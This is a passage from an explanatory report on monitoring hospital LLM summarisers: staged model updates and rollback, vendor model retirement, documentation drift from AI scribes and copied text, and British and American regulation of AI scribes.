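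For a few kinds of error, a hospital could set a rule that does not depend on statistics. It would hold the release until a clinician has investigated if the new version lists a stopped anticoagulant as current, puts a tumour on the wrong side or leaves out a severe allergy in any reference record that the old version got right. The investigation may reveal a fault that staff can correct in the prompt. One such error does not prove that the new version is worse, since the old one may make the same mistake on other records.

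Small losses can also add up. If five updates each raise the serious error rate by one percentage point, it goes from 2% to 7%, even though every update stayed within a two-point margin. Delegates at the February workshop wanted manufacturers to explain in their plans how they will track this cumulative change. One way is to compare each new version with both its predecessor and the originally approved version, which requires keeping the original's output.

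Thresholds for monitoring after release also have to be realistic. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops*, on a March 2025 meeting, describes a proposal for two: a lower one that triggers closer monitoring and a higher one that triggers intervention. Participants mentioned a 5% deviation from the benchmark as an example. A 5% relative rise in a 2% serious-error rate would bring it to 2.1%, and detecting that change would take more than 300,000 summaries per version. The same threshold might work well for average summary length.

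### Releasing the new version in stages

Even a large test can miss problems, so a hospital should release a new version in stages. It can run the version silently beside the old one, then release it to one ward, and extend it to the others only if the results are good. If a hospital produces 1,000 summaries a day and the new version makes serious errors in 4% of them, a full release would produce 560 faulty summaries in two weeks, compared with 28 for a release to 5% of users.

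*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* recommends setting stopping criteria in advance. For example, the hospital could check 100 summaries from the first ward and stop if at least five contain a serious error. If the true rate is still 2%, this rule stops the release by mistake about 5% of the time. It has a 98% chance of stopping a version with a 10% error rate, but only a 37% chance of stopping one with 4%. A small first stage protects patients against a very bad update, but the hospital still needs the larger comparison to detect a moderate decline.

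Duke released its Scout assistant gradually, although this was a new product rather than a model update. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial, a limited launch that began with 213 users, a security review and finally access for 8,306 accounts in July 2026. Over the first ten months 867 people used Scout, and another 1,768 joined in the 29 days after the full launch. A team that planned its checks around the pace of the limited launch would have had far too few reviewers.

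During the same period, Duke also replaced the option to search a patient's entire record with a two-year window. Nearly a third of tasks in May 2026 had used the full record. A shorter window saves money, since the median task cost $1.51 with the full record and $0.13 with a 30-day window. But it could exclude the only note that explains why a patient stopped a drug three years ago. Yeh and colleagues did not re-evaluate Scout's accuracy in this study. A change control plan for a summariser should cover the selection of notes as well as the model.

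### Going back to the old version

A staged release is much safer if the hospital can return to the old version quickly. Delegates at the February workshop thought a plan should specify what triggers a return, who tells the users and what happens when a version is retired. The hospital might go back to the previous model, use another AI system or work without AI, though working without AI may be difficult if staffing and routines depend on the summaries. NHS England also distinguishes local from national suspension, depending on whether the necessary correction affects one group of users or the whole system.

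To restore the old version, staff need its prompt, settings and rules for selecting notes as well as the model, because nobody has tested the old model with a prompt written for the new one. They also need a list of the summaries that the faulty version produced, because switching it off does not correct a wrong drug in a letter that has already gone to a family doctor.

Returning to the previous model can also introduce errors. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested models that judge whether a document is relevant to a search. With one prompt, moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 caused a 6.7% regression, while moving back lost 21.8% of the newer model's correct judgements. If a new summariser has one serious fault but corrects several others, a hospital may do better to switch it off only for the affected patients than to return to the old model.

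### When the vendor has withdrawn the old version

None of this works if the vendor has already withdrawn the old model. Verma and colleagues lost one of their two best models this way, before they could test it on further cases. Developers often respond to a withdrawal without much testing. *When the Model Retires* (2026) analysed 3,933 changes made in response to withdrawals in open-source applications. Most developers who named a new model stayed with the same provider and typically took its designated successor, but only 4.5% of the change descriptions mentioned an evaluation or regression tests. Developers of hospital software may test more carefully, but they face the same deadline.

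The best protection is to store the old model's output while the model is still available. A hospital can run the old model several times on every reference record, keep the summaries and have clinicians mark the serious errors. It can then compare these with a replacement's summaries of the same records, even after the old model is no longer available. Stanford's reruns use clinician-approved answers for a similar purpose, but those answers can't be used to measure how often the old model went wrong.

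If nobody stored the approved version's output, the hospital can no longer measure whether the replacement is better or worse. It should treat the replacement as a new product, check its summaries against full records and apply absolute limits, such as a serious-error rate below 2%. It can also use the ratings from the original validation, but cautiously, because the patients, notes and raters may have changed. Until the replacement passes, clinicians can work from the full records, at least for patients for whom an error would be most dangerous.

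A hospital could instead keep a reserve model on its own servers, where no provider can withdraw it. The Gemma results suggest that a hospital can't assume a small model is a safe substitute. Gemma's critical hallucinations fell from 13 to six when the software could check and revise each note up to five times instead of three, but GPT-4.1 had only one. The automated checker accepted 83% of these Gemma notes, compared with 98% for GPT-4.1. The reserve might be good enough for the notes that pass, with clinicians writing the rest, but the hospital has to test it before it is needed.

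NHS England also needs a new judge model. It used Claude Sonnet 3.7 both to write the original summaries and to score them, so it will lose its old summariser and its judge together when the provider withdraws that model. The team can prepare by testing a new judge against the old one while both are available.

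## When notes change: AI scribes, copied text and the summariser's input

A hospital's summaries can change even when its model, prompt and retrieval software stay the same, because clinicians change how they write notes. AI scribes are the clearest current example of this documentation drift. The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) reports that 698 of the 1,565 physicians it studied (45%) adopted a scribe between January 2023 and April 2025. *AI platform reduces paperwork for WashU Medicine and BJC physicians* (Reynolds, 2026) reports that WashU Medicine and BJC Health in St Louis began offering one to their physicians in 2026, after a pilot with nearly 500 of them.

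Many clinicians can use AI scribes even when few notes come from them. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* covers an emergency department network where half of the 329 clinicians used a scribe, but only about 8% of the 315,242 notes came from one. A summariser in such a network has to summarise a mix of typed, copied and AI-drafted notes.

### What scribes do to notes

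Studies disagree about how much scribes lengthen notes, and one found that they shorten them.

| Setting | Average characters without a scribe | Average characters with a scribe | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual primary care visits, Massachusetts | 7,489 | 13,629 | +82% |
| The same 92 clinicians, before and after | 4,326 | 4,548 | +5% |
| Emergency department, Stanford | 11,087 | 9,442 | −690 characters after adjustment, or about −6% |

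Castro, McCoy and colleagues (2026) report the Massachusetts figures in *Psychiatric Documentation and Management in Primary Care With Artificial Intelligence Scribe Use*. They compared about 5,000 AI-scribed notes with as many unscribed notes from the year before, matching patients by age, sex, race and history of depression. Human scribes wrote even longer notes, averaging 16,252 characters, so much of the increase may come from having a scribe of any kind write down the whole conversation. The researchers also had no data on the clinicians, and those who took up the AI scribe may already have written longer notes.

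*Evaluation of an Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation Platform for Clinicians* avoids that problem by following the same clinicians from three months before they got a scribe to three months after. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* (Preiksaitis, Alvarez and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford study, adjusts for the patient's condition and the physician's habits. But the Stanford physicians decided case by case whether to use the scribe, and used it more for less ill patients. A hospital can't assume that any of these figures apply to it, so it has to measure its own notes.

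Length is also a poor guide to content. Van Linschoten, van Loon and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient scribe in general practice*, observed 535 consultations by 12 Dutch family doctors, who worked for two days without a scribe and two days with one. With the scribe, the section for the patient's own account grew by 15%, yet the notes recorded 20% fewer symptoms. The treatment plan section grew by 57% but contained only 18% more items. Almost all the doctors said the scribe did not summarise the physical examination correctly, so they typed that part themselves.

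In Massachusetts, a language model found more signs of psychiatric symptoms in the AI-scribed notes, although patients in all groups had similar scores on a depression questionnaire. But clinicians entered a depression code at only 9% of the AI-scribed visits, compared with 12% of unscribed visits in the same period. This may be partly because fewer patients in the AI group had an earlier depression code (17% against 20%). Still, a summariser that reads the notes might now mention low mood more often, while one that relies on the coded problem list might mention it less.

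Evidence on quality is mixed too. In a Veterans Health Administration study that UW Medicine describes, 11 AI scribes and 18 human note-takers wrote notes from recordings of the same five visits, and 30 raters scored the notes without knowing who wrote them. The AI notes scored lower for thoroughness, organisation and usefulness, according to TechTarget's *AI scribe note quality under question as adoption grows*. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compared 18 pairs of notes from an outpatient clinic and found the AI notes more thorough (4.56 against 3.94 out of 5) but slightly less accurate (4.67 against 4.83). The studies may differ on thoroughness because the clinic notes came from ordinary practice, where clinicians have less time than volunteers in a study.

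Clinicians edit the drafts in different ways before the text reaches the record. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, clinicians deleted only 5% of the AI's 44,589 words and added 18,140 of their own. But *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) found that clinicians mainly cut and condensed the drafts.

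Clinicians' edits also change how certain a draft sounds. According to *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026), edits to replaced passages added words of doubt, such as "possible" or "likely", more often than they removed them. This suggests that drafts can state things too firmly, and that some of this overconfidence remains when a doctor signs without editing. The pattern differed between vendors, so switching scribes may change a hospital's notes again.

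Even notes that clinicians type themselves may change. Subramanian and Rosner ask whether people who work with AI text will begin to imitate its patterns, including its errors. If they do, notes written without an AI scribe will gradually become a less reliable baseline.

### Copied text and templates

Clinical notes were changing long before AI scribes arrived. In *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022) analysed 104 million notes from Penn Medicine in Philadelphia. Half of the words repeated earlier text about the same patient, and the share rose from 33% in 2015 to 54% in 2020. Some of the rise may be an artefact, because the collection started in 2015 and notes from that year had few earlier notes to match. Penn's hospitals also changed record systems during the period.

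Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026) avoided the first problem in *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact on Creation and Propagation* by using the record system's log of where each character came from. In an Oregon intensive care unit, the copied share of text in residents' notes rose from 42% in 2017 to 56% in 2022, while the share residents typed or dictated fell from 18% to 9%.

One reviewer then compared the copied passages in 173 notes with medication records, orders and test reports, and found errors in 86% of the notes, about three per note. One copied passage stated that the team was stopping dobutamine, a heart drug, although they had since restarted it. The reviewer did not check the typed text, so the study can't show that copying produces more errors than typing. Notes with a larger share of copied text contained more outdated statements, but the correlation was weak (0.22).

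Templates also affect notes, though there is less evidence about changing them. Grattan and colleagues cite an earlier project that shortened notes with purpose-built templates and training. Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use*, attribute part of the growth in notes to billing incentives and legal pressures. A new billing rule could therefore change notes across a whole hospital within weeks. For instance, if payment no longer depended on a full examination, clinicians might stop recording normal findings, and a summariser could no longer tell a normal examination from one that nobody did. Such a change is plausible, but none of these studies measured one.

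### How changed notes reach the summary

Longer notes can push older ones past an input limit. Epic's outpatient tool at UCLA accepts 24,000 characters, enough for three complete notes of the average length in Massachusetts before AI scribes, but only one of the average length with them. For a patient who comes once a year, that means one year of notes instead of three. The assistant in Brussels, which accepts 50,000 characters, would go from six such notes to three. If notes grew by only 5%, as they did for the 92 clinicians, neither limit would matter much more than before. These are calculations from averages, and nobody has yet shown that scribes' notes have pushed important information out of a working summariser's input.

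If a summariser reads a fixed number of notes, it covers a shorter period when clinicians write more often. A summariser that reads the latest 30 notes covers six weeks if a patient's clinicians write five a week, but only three weeks if they write ten. At the faster rate, a cardiologist's note of 3 March would drop out of the input before the end of the month. Short notes also take up places that longer ones could fill. At Penn, a telephone note contained 42 words of new text on average and a hospital admission note 798, so 19 telephone notes would use 19 of the 30 places while adding about as much new text as one admission note. It is not known whether AI scribes increase the number of notes, but filing AI-written summaries as separate notes would.

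Copied errors can look like confirmed facts. Forty notes that list apixaban may all repeat one entry typed years ago, but a model that treats them as separate observations has 40 pieces of evidence that the patient takes the drug, against one that the patient doesn't. Grattan and colleagues show that outdated statements are common in copied text, but they did not run a summariser on it, so it is uncertain how strongly repetition affects current models.

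One response is to remove copied text before the model reads the record. Cahoon and colleagues built software called TRACE that deletes template text and keeps only the first instance of each copied passage. In the records of 1,000 Stanford patients, it removed 47% of the text, or about 220,000 tokens per patient. They also asked a model to extract facts such as other illnesses and delivery complications from the records of two smaller groups of patients, where TRACE removed 24% and 31% of the text. Average accuracy hardly changed: on a scale from 0 to 1, it rose by 0.004 in one group and fell by 0.009 in the other. They did not test summaries, which depend more on the order of events. If a doctor stops apixaban and later restarts it with a sentence copied from the original note, TRACE would delete the sentence that records the restart.

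### When one model's output becomes another's input

A scribe's mistake can also become part of the record a summariser works from. Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026) tested this in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, using the records of 300 hospital admissions from MIMIC-III, a research database that predates language models. Seven models wrote the hospital course for each patient twice, first from the original record and then from a version the researchers had altered.

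In the first experiment, the researchers inserted AI summaries of earlier notes until these made up between 5% and 50% of the record. For comparison, they inserted equal amounts of copied human text or template text. The AI summaries made all seven models' hospital courses less similar to the ones doctors had written. When AI text made up half of the record, the main model's accuracy rating from an automated judge was 0.47 points lower on a five-point scale than with copied snippets. Human text that another model had only reworded had no clear effect, so the cause seems to be the content of the AI summaries and not their style.

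Liu and colleagues call the decline modest, at about half the variation between repeated runs of the same model. With a quarter of the record AI-written, the main model made about four more statements per hospital course, and a smaller share of them matched the doctor's version. But the share that contradicted the doctor's version hardly changed. The judge compared statements with the doctor's text, not the source record, so true details that the doctor had left out also counted against the model. Some of the decline may therefore reflect unneeded detail rather than error.

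In their second, more worrying experiment, they planted a diagnosis that appeared nowhere in the patient's record, worded as a possibility doctors had yet to rule out. The main model repeated the planted diagnosis in 25% of cases when it was one that often accompanies the patient's main illness, and in 16% when it was one that does so less often. Among five other models, the rates ranged from 3% to 31%. The models nearly always kept the word "possible" or similar wording, and the usual quality scores did not fall.

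A clinician reviewed 24 of these cases and considered only 14 of the planted diagnoses truly unsupported. Seven of the 14 reached the summary, and the clinician thought five of those seven would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change of treatment. The sample was designed to contain many repeated diagnoses, so seven in 14 is not an estimate of how often unsupported diagnoses reach summaries in practice.

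The two models with the best accuracy ratings on the original records repeated the planted diagnoses most often. That makes sense, because a model that follows the record closely will also repeat its errors. The summary is then faithful to the record, so an automated judge that compares the two will pass it. Reviewers can find the mistake only with evidence from outside the notes, such as a test result, a recording of the consultation or the memory of the doctor who was there.

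The experiment shows that models can pass on such errors, but it doesn't measure how often scribes make them, because the researchers planted every diagnosis themselves. They also tested openly available models, not the strongest commercial ones. Anderson and colleagues found that scribes do make mistakes, but it is unknown how many of these remain after a doctor edits the note and later reach a summary.

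### Does a general model drift?

Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025) doubt that changing notes should be the main worry. In *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, they contrast these models with older medical AI, such as a model trained to predict sepsis from one hospital's data. The older kind of model fits the patients it was trained on, so it gets worse as patients and practices change. A large language model was never trained for one task in one population, and nearly every clinical task is already unlike its training data. In their view, a hospital therefore can't assume that the model will get worse when the data change.

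One proposal, capability-based monitoring, groups tools by the ability they share instead of monitoring each tool separately. These abilities include summarising, extracting information, classifying, answering questions, simplifying and translating. For each ability, automated judges and other metrics screen outputs often and cheaply, and people review the flagged outputs. Stanford's count of unsupported claims is one such metric.

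Kellogg and colleagues illustrate the benefit with an imaginary hospital that uses AI for discharge summaries, scribe notes and patient instructions. Each tool occasionally leaves something out, but too rarely for anyone to see a pattern. When the hospital pools reports of these omissions, it finds that they occur when the input exceeds a certain length and fixes all three tools by shortening the input.

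Reviewers can detect a rise in serious errors sooner by pooling outputs from several tools. Detecting a rise from 2% to 4% takes about 1,140 outputs from each period, the same number as for comparing two model versions. If reviewers check 400 outputs a month from each of three tools, they need almost three months to collect that many from one tool, but only one month if they pool all three. This works only if the fault affects the three tools about equally.

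Many effects of changed notes are local, though. Suppose a new cardiology template raises the serious-error rate in that department's summaries from 2% to 12%, and cardiology accounts for 4% of all summaries. The hospital-wide rate rises only from 2% to 2.4%, and a change that small would probably go unnoticed in the pooled figures. Kellogg and colleagues accept that very high-risk uses will probably still need their own monitoring. A hospital can also break the pooled figures down by department, note type and input length.

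Their scheme has a bigger gap when one AI tool feeds another. It treats the scribe and the discharge summariser as separate examples of the same ability, but in a hospital the scribe often writes the notes that the summariser reads. If the scribe invents a possible diagnosis and the summariser repeats it, checking the summary against the notes won't reveal the error. The hospital has to check the scribe's notes against the consultation to catch it.

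Kellogg and colleagues are right that decline is not inevitable, but they do not rule it out. They expect models to behave differently across populations in ways that are hard to predict, and their own example depends on longer inputs. Much of the disagreement comes from treating the model and the summariser as the same thing. The model may be as capable as before, but an input limit can keep the summariser from including an important note. The usual warnings about drift still apply to tools that a hospital has trained on its own documents, because these are closer to the older kind of AI.

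### What to measure in the notes

A hospital should start measuring its notes before it introduces AI scribes, because it can't easily reconstruct the baseline afterwards. The simplest measures are note length, the number of notes per patient per week and the mix of note types, each by department. If the summariser has an input limit, the hospital should also log how much of each record was left out and how many days the selected notes cover. These last two measures are the most useful because they show whether longer notes are displacing older ones.

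The share of copied or AI-drafted text takes more work to measure. Epic's database has a table that attributes the characters in a note to their source, and Preiksaitis and colleagues used it to identify notes with AI-written text. These data are less reliable when the scribe is separate from the record system. Only two of the 12 Dutch doctors had a scribe linked directly to the record. The others pasted its text in by hand, so a log could easily count it as copied. Castro and colleagues instead searched for a statement that the patient had consented to the scribe, which misses any note without one. A hospital should also ask its scribe vendor which version produced each draft, because a new scribe model can change the notes just as a new summariser model changes the summaries.

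A hospital without such logs can measure repetition from the text alone. Steinkamp and colleagues checked every run of ten consecutive words in each note and counted it as duplicated if it had appeared earlier in that patient's notes. This method misses paraphrases, a growing weakness because AI tools reword text easily. Bedi and colleagues counted sentences that shared at least 80% of their distinct words with an earlier sentence, and found that 20% of sentences in their hospital collection repeated something from the same admission.

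Missing fields and outdated entries are worth tracking too, such as the share of notes with an empty examination section or the share of stopped drugs still on the medication list. If empty examination sections become much more common in the week a department adopts a new template, staff can check the template first.

Software can also judge the quality of the writing. In *Automating the quality monitoring of a hospital discharge summary improvement project*, Hudson, James and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 1,876 discharge summaries that clinicians at Salford Royal Hospital in England had rated. The clinicians had rated about 47 a month, taking more than eight minutes on each. With so few, a true rate of 70% "perfect" entries could easily appear as anything from 57% to 83% in any month. With 1,000 a month, the range narrows to about 67% to 73%, and an apparent dip at the end of 2019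 disappeared.

The model was least reliable for medication changes, where it classed 27% of the imperfect entries as perfect. It also rated how complete and clear the text was without comparing it with the patient's record. Hudson and colleagues warn that their model may itself drift if documentation practices change, and recommend regular manual checks.

### A worked example of the stability index

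The population stability index condenses a change in the mix of notes into one number. Staff sort notes into bands, for example by length, and compare the share in each band now with the share in a baseline period:

PSI = Σ (*q* − *p*) × ln(*q*/*p*),

where *p* is a band's old share, *q* is its new share and ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose that after a scribe rollout the share of short notes falls from 50% to 30% and the share of long notes doubles from 20% to 40%.

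| Length of note | Old share | New share | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 50% | 30% | −0.20 × ln(0.6) = 0.102 |
| Medium | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Long | 20% | 40% | 0.20 × ln(2) = 0.139 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.241 |

By a common rule of thumb, an index below 0.1 means little change, 0.1 to 0.25 a moderate change and anything higher a large one. This hospital's index is about 0.24, so it should investigate. The cut-offs are only conventions, and the index depends on how staff divide the notes into bands. If they had combined short and medium notes into one band, the same change would have given an index of 0.20.

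The alarm is a reason to check summaries, but it doesn't show that they have become worse. The formula doesn't measure errors, and it gives the same 0.24 if notes become shorter by the same amount. The effect on summaries depends on how well the summariser handles each length band. If it makes serious errors in 2% of summaries based on short notes, 3% of those based on medium notes and 6% of those based on long notes, the overall rate rises from 3.1% to 3.9%. If it handles all three equally well, the rate stays the same. The lower scores for long notes in the PDSQI-9 study make a rise more likely, but they are too weak as evidence to settle the question.

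It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and overlook a harmful change because the index hasn't moved. If cardiologists move "apixaban stopped" from its own heading into the middle of a paragraph, the notes stay the same length and the index for length stays at zero, even if the summariser now misses the stopped drug in every such note.

Clinical laboratories have a similar problem when they use the flow of patients' results to detect a faulty analyser. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment* (Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad, 2026) points out that the season, referral patterns and the share of inpatients also change the results, so laboratories have to control false alarms. A hospital can reduce false alarms by comparing each department's notes with those from the same month a year earlier, and by not calculating the index from too few notes. With three bands and only 47 notes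 in each period, chance produces an average index of about 0.09.

After an alarm, reviewers should check a sample of summaries from each length band against the full records. If the error rate within each band is the same as before, any overall rise comes from the larger share of long notes, and shortening the input may help. If the error rate has risen within a band, something else has changed, perhaps the wording of the notes or the model.

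### Renewing the reference set

Neither a fixed reference set nor Stanford's repeated extraction of old records can detect documentation drift, because both cover only past dates. The hospital has to add recent records while keeping scores comparable over time.

It can do this by keeping the original records as a fixed core, adding a dated batch of recent records every few months, and scoring each batch separately. A change in the core score then suggests a change in the model or the prompt. To find out whether the notes have become harder to summarise, staff run the same version of the summariser on the core and the newest batch on the same day.

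Suppose the summariser makes a serious error in 18 of 300 core records (6%) and 36 of 300 recent ones (12%). The model and prompt are identical, so the difference comes from the records or from chance. Chance alone is unlikely to explain it, because the 95% confidence interval for the increase (about 1.5 to 10.5 percentage points) excludes zero. With 100 records in each batch, the same error rates would have been inconclusive.

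The recent patients may simply be sicker. Staff can limit this problem by choosing records with a similar mix of specialties, diagnoses and recent drug changes. They should not match the batches on note length or number of notes, because that would remove the change they want to detect. They can also borrow Liu and colleagues' paired design and run the summariser on each recent record with and without its copied text. If the summariser makes fewer errors without the copied text, copying is a likely cause, because the patient is the same in both runs.

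Old records eventually become too unlike current ones to be worth the reviewers' time. Before retiring a batch, the hospital should score the current summariser on both that batch and its replacement, and keep both scores so that it can still compare later results with earlier ones.

Once scribes have written part of the record, experts who approve the reference answers from the notes alone can adopt the same errors as the summariser. They should also check evidence that doesn't depend on the notes, as Grattan and colleagues did with medication records, signed orders and test reports. If a scribe had wrongly written "continues apixaban" on 3 March and the experts had relied on that note, a summary that correctly said "off apixaban" would be marked wrong.

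## What the rules require in Britain, the United States and the European Union

Whether anyone has to run these checks depends largely on whether the summariser is legally a medical device. The manufacturer of a device must show that it is safe, monitor it once it is in use (post-market surveillance) and report serious incidents to the regulator. Most of these duties do not apply to other software, which leaves health service standards, contracts and voluntary guidance.

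In Britain, the United States and the European Union, a product's regulatory status depends mainly on its intended purpose, meaning what the manufacturer claims it is for. Two summarisers that run on the same model can therefore face very different legal requirements.

### Britain's two positions on AI scribes

British authorities have mostly dealt with this question for AI scribes. In April 2025 NHS England published guidance that in effect treated every scribe as a medical device, according to *New MHRA guidance on regulation of Ambient Voice Technology (AI Scribes)*, by the law firm Bristows. Two months later, according to SSLMCs, a body representing family doctors, NHS England told the health service that any scribe that summarises consultations needed at least Class I status, the lowest class of device. It also made Class I status a condition of joining its registry of scribe suppliers.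 This was a purchasing condition, since NHS England doesn't decide what counts as a device.

On 29 July 2026 the MHRA, the regulator that interprets device law, published *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026). Under this guidance, a scribe is not a medical device if it only transcribes or summarises a consultation for a clinician to review. NHS England removed its own account of device law from its guidance and now expects suppliers to register with the MHRA only where the law requires it. According to *AVT* (2026), by the law firm Mills & Reeve, the MHRA was clarifying existing law, not changing it. The practical change for suppliers was still large, because NHS England had dropped a condition of selling to the NHS.

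The Class I requirement brought a legal duty to monitor the product and report serious incidents. Hospitals lost little independent testing when the requirement ended, because an Approved Body has to assess only devices in Class IIa or above.

The MHRA illustrates its reasoning with nine invented products. Two are scribes with identical functions, but only one is a medical device, because its maker claims that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning and improves patient outcomes". Another product, which offers optional "insights" that suggest diagnoses or treatments, is a device even though its maker describes it as an administrative aid and displays a warning on the screen, because a disclaimer doesn't cancel a medical claim made elsewhere. A scribe that supplies decisive information for a diagnosis, such as the probability that a patient has a disease, belongs in Class IIa and needs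 an Approved Body's certificate.

### Does the reasoning cover summaries of existing records?

The July guidance is about software that listens to consultations, so it doesn't settle whether a tool that only reads old notes is a medical device. The closest example is a product that drafts a discharge summary or letter and may take information from the patient's electronic record. The MHRA does not consider this product a device, because it presents existing information for a clinician to edit and isn't meant to derive or recommend anything new.

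By that reasoning, a tool that writes "Atrial fibrillation; off apixaban since 3 March after a stomach bleed" is probably not a device either. It probably would be a device if it added "consider restarting an anticoagulant". It could also become one without any change to the software if the supplier advertised that its summaries help doctors choose treatments.

However, a pre-visit summary would be harder for a supplier to describe as purely administrative than a discharge summary. A discharge summary documents care that has already taken place, and the clinician who edits it has often seen the patient. A doctor reads a pre-visit summary to decide what to do next, and may not open the notes behind it. NHS England still intends to put its own Safe Summarisation tool in Class I, although the July guidance might not require this.

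### What suppliers and hospitals in England still have to do

Two NHS safety standards apply in England whether or not a product is a medical device. DCB0129 requires suppliers to manage clinical risks, keep safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer. DCB0160 places similar duties on the hospital that uses the product. In its *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, NHS England also asks hospitals for a safety case (a reasoned argument that the product is safe enough to use), a hazard log and a monitoring plan.

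NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that health bodies must "have regard to" these standards, which is less than a duty to comply. Parliament has since created a duty to comply with information standards, in force since 7 July 2025, and a power to extend such a duty to IT suppliers, in force since 5 February 2026. Neither yet applies to DCB0129 or DCB0160, whose current versions date from 2018, but NHS England expects to use them for future revisions. A consultation on revising both standards closed on 11 September 2026, according to NHS England's page on DCB0160, *Clinical Risk Management* (2018). Until the new versions arrive, a supplier's main reason to comply is commercial, because breaching DCB0129 could disqualify it from supplying the NHS, as Bristows notes.

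Under the two standards, a supplier must apply its risk assessment to any change in the software, and a hospital must do the same when the system it uses is modified or updated, according to Safehand's *Review of the DCB 0129/0160 standards part 4* (2025). A new model should therefore prompt a fresh assessment by both, provided the hospital knows about it. But a risk assessment does not necessarily include testing the model's output. When NHS England changed models, it noticed the fall in readability only after it had generated summaries.

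A change in the notes is easier to miss. If a hospital introduces a scribe whose notes feed an existing summariser, the update clause doesn't clearly apply to the summariser, because nobody has modified it. The hospital does have to assess the scribe, and a careful safety officer would ask which other systems use its notes. For medical devices, the NHS AI and Digital Regulations Service's *Managing changes to medical devices after adoption* states more explicitly that a significant change in the operating environment, not only in the device, may call for a new safety evaluation.

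People who work with the standards know about some of these weaknesses. NHS England held 11 focus groups in the first half of 2025 with suppliers, health and care providers and safety officers. Participants wanted the standards to stay mandatory but thought they were weak on AI governance and on monitoring after a system goes live.

NHS England goes further than the standards in its advice on scribes. It advises hospitals to collect and analyse monitoring data independently of the manufacturer, and to compare the supplier's reported performance with what they observe themselves. This is good advice for summarisers too. A supplier might report that 1% of statements are wrong because it used an automated judge that misses half the errors, and a hospital that relied on the supplier's data would have no way to find out. Formally, however, the advice covers scribes, including those that draw on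 the patient's record, but not summarisers that work from the record alone.

Hospitals can't treat a listing on the supplier registry as proof of accuracy, because suppliers certify themselves and NHS England only checks that their submissions are complete. If a patient sues over an error, the hospital trust may face the claim, because it can't transfer its duty of care to a software company.

NHS England also tells hospitals to review any change in a product's functions, in case the change turns it into a medical device. A new panel of suggested next steps would call for this review, but a model update that doubled the number of omissions without changing the product's functions would not.

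One British document, NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), mentions model updates directly. It is a letter to NHS leaders signed by NHS England's chief digital, data and technology officer and the MHRA's chief executive. It says boards that deploy scribes should make sure their contracts let them monitor performance, audit the supplier and manage changes, "including at AI model update milestones". Once such a clause is in a contract, it binds the supplier, but the hospital doesn't have to use its right to look into an update.

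### The dispute over the July guidance

The Royal College of Physicians, a professional body for doctors, objected that scribes do more than transcribe, because they select which information is important enough to include. The College calls them "inference machines" because that selection can influence a doctor's decisions. It also objected that similar products could face different rules depending on how their makers market them, as the two identical scribes in the guidance do. The College expects more of the responsibility for a scribe's omissions to fall on individual clinicians and trusts. Anne Kinderlerer, its digital health lead, warned that failures could damage public confidence and lead to tighter restrictions.

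This objection is at least as strong for record summaries, because their readers usually have no memory of the consultation to check them against.

In National Health Executive's *MHRA and NHS England clarify rules for AI clinical scribes*, the MHRA's chief executive, Lawrence Tallon, says that hospitals, suppliers and clinicians had all asked which products were regulated. He expects the clarification to speed up the use of lower-risk tools and give clinicians more time for patients, while products that support diagnosis or treatment remain regulated. In *Ambient voice technology regulation* (2026), the technology trade body techUK welcomed the clarification, and Bristows thinks the earlier uncertainty had delayed adoption.

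The argument for treating plain summaries as low-risk depends on clinicians checking them. Doctors and patient advocates quoted in the BMJ's *AI scribes* say that doctors have no training in judging how accurate these products are. Evidence from discharge summaries supports their concern, since residents at NYU Langone left more errors in AI drafts than in texts written by physicians.

The College's argument is less convincing if it expects device status to solve the problem, because a Class I manufacturer could still have certified its own scribe without an independent test. In September 2026, a commission that the MHRA set up to advise on AI regulation similarly found that self-declared Class I software leaves regulators with a limited understanding of the risks and benefits to patients, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*.

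Incident reporting was not working well either. The MHRA received five reports about ambient voice products through its Yellow Card scheme in a year, according to Health Service Journal figures cited by Patient Safety Learning. The reported problems included incorrect information and failures to save files. Experts told the journal that many providers didn't know about the scheme or were too busy to use it, so the low number is weak evidence of the products' safety.

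England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) announced an investigation on 6 August 2026, eight days after the guidance came out. HSSIB's *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals* explains that hospitals are adopting scribes quickly while nobody fully understands the safety implications, and that earlier work focused on efficiency. The investigation will examine how scribes have contributed or could contribute to harm in acute adult care, what the risks are and who is accountable for them. The report is due in summer 2027. Mills & Reeve expect the investigation to cover scribes that are not medical devices, which would be especially useful because the MHRA has no jurisdiction over them.

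Britain's rules may change again. An independent commission recommended continuous monitoring of AI devices in real use, stronger enforcement powers and staged authorisation, in which new models first work under close supervision (MHRA, *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint*, 2026). HTN reports that the commission also wants a clearer definition of a medical device and a way to authorise changes in advance. The government had not yet responded when the recommendations came out. Most of them concern medical devices, so they would not apply to a plain summariser unless the definition changed to include it.

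### The four American criteria

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 takes some software that supports clinical decisions out of the legal definition of a device. To qualify, the software has to meet all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images or signals, such as the trace from a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information about a patient, or general medical information such as a guideline.
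3. It supports health professionals or gives them recommendations on prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
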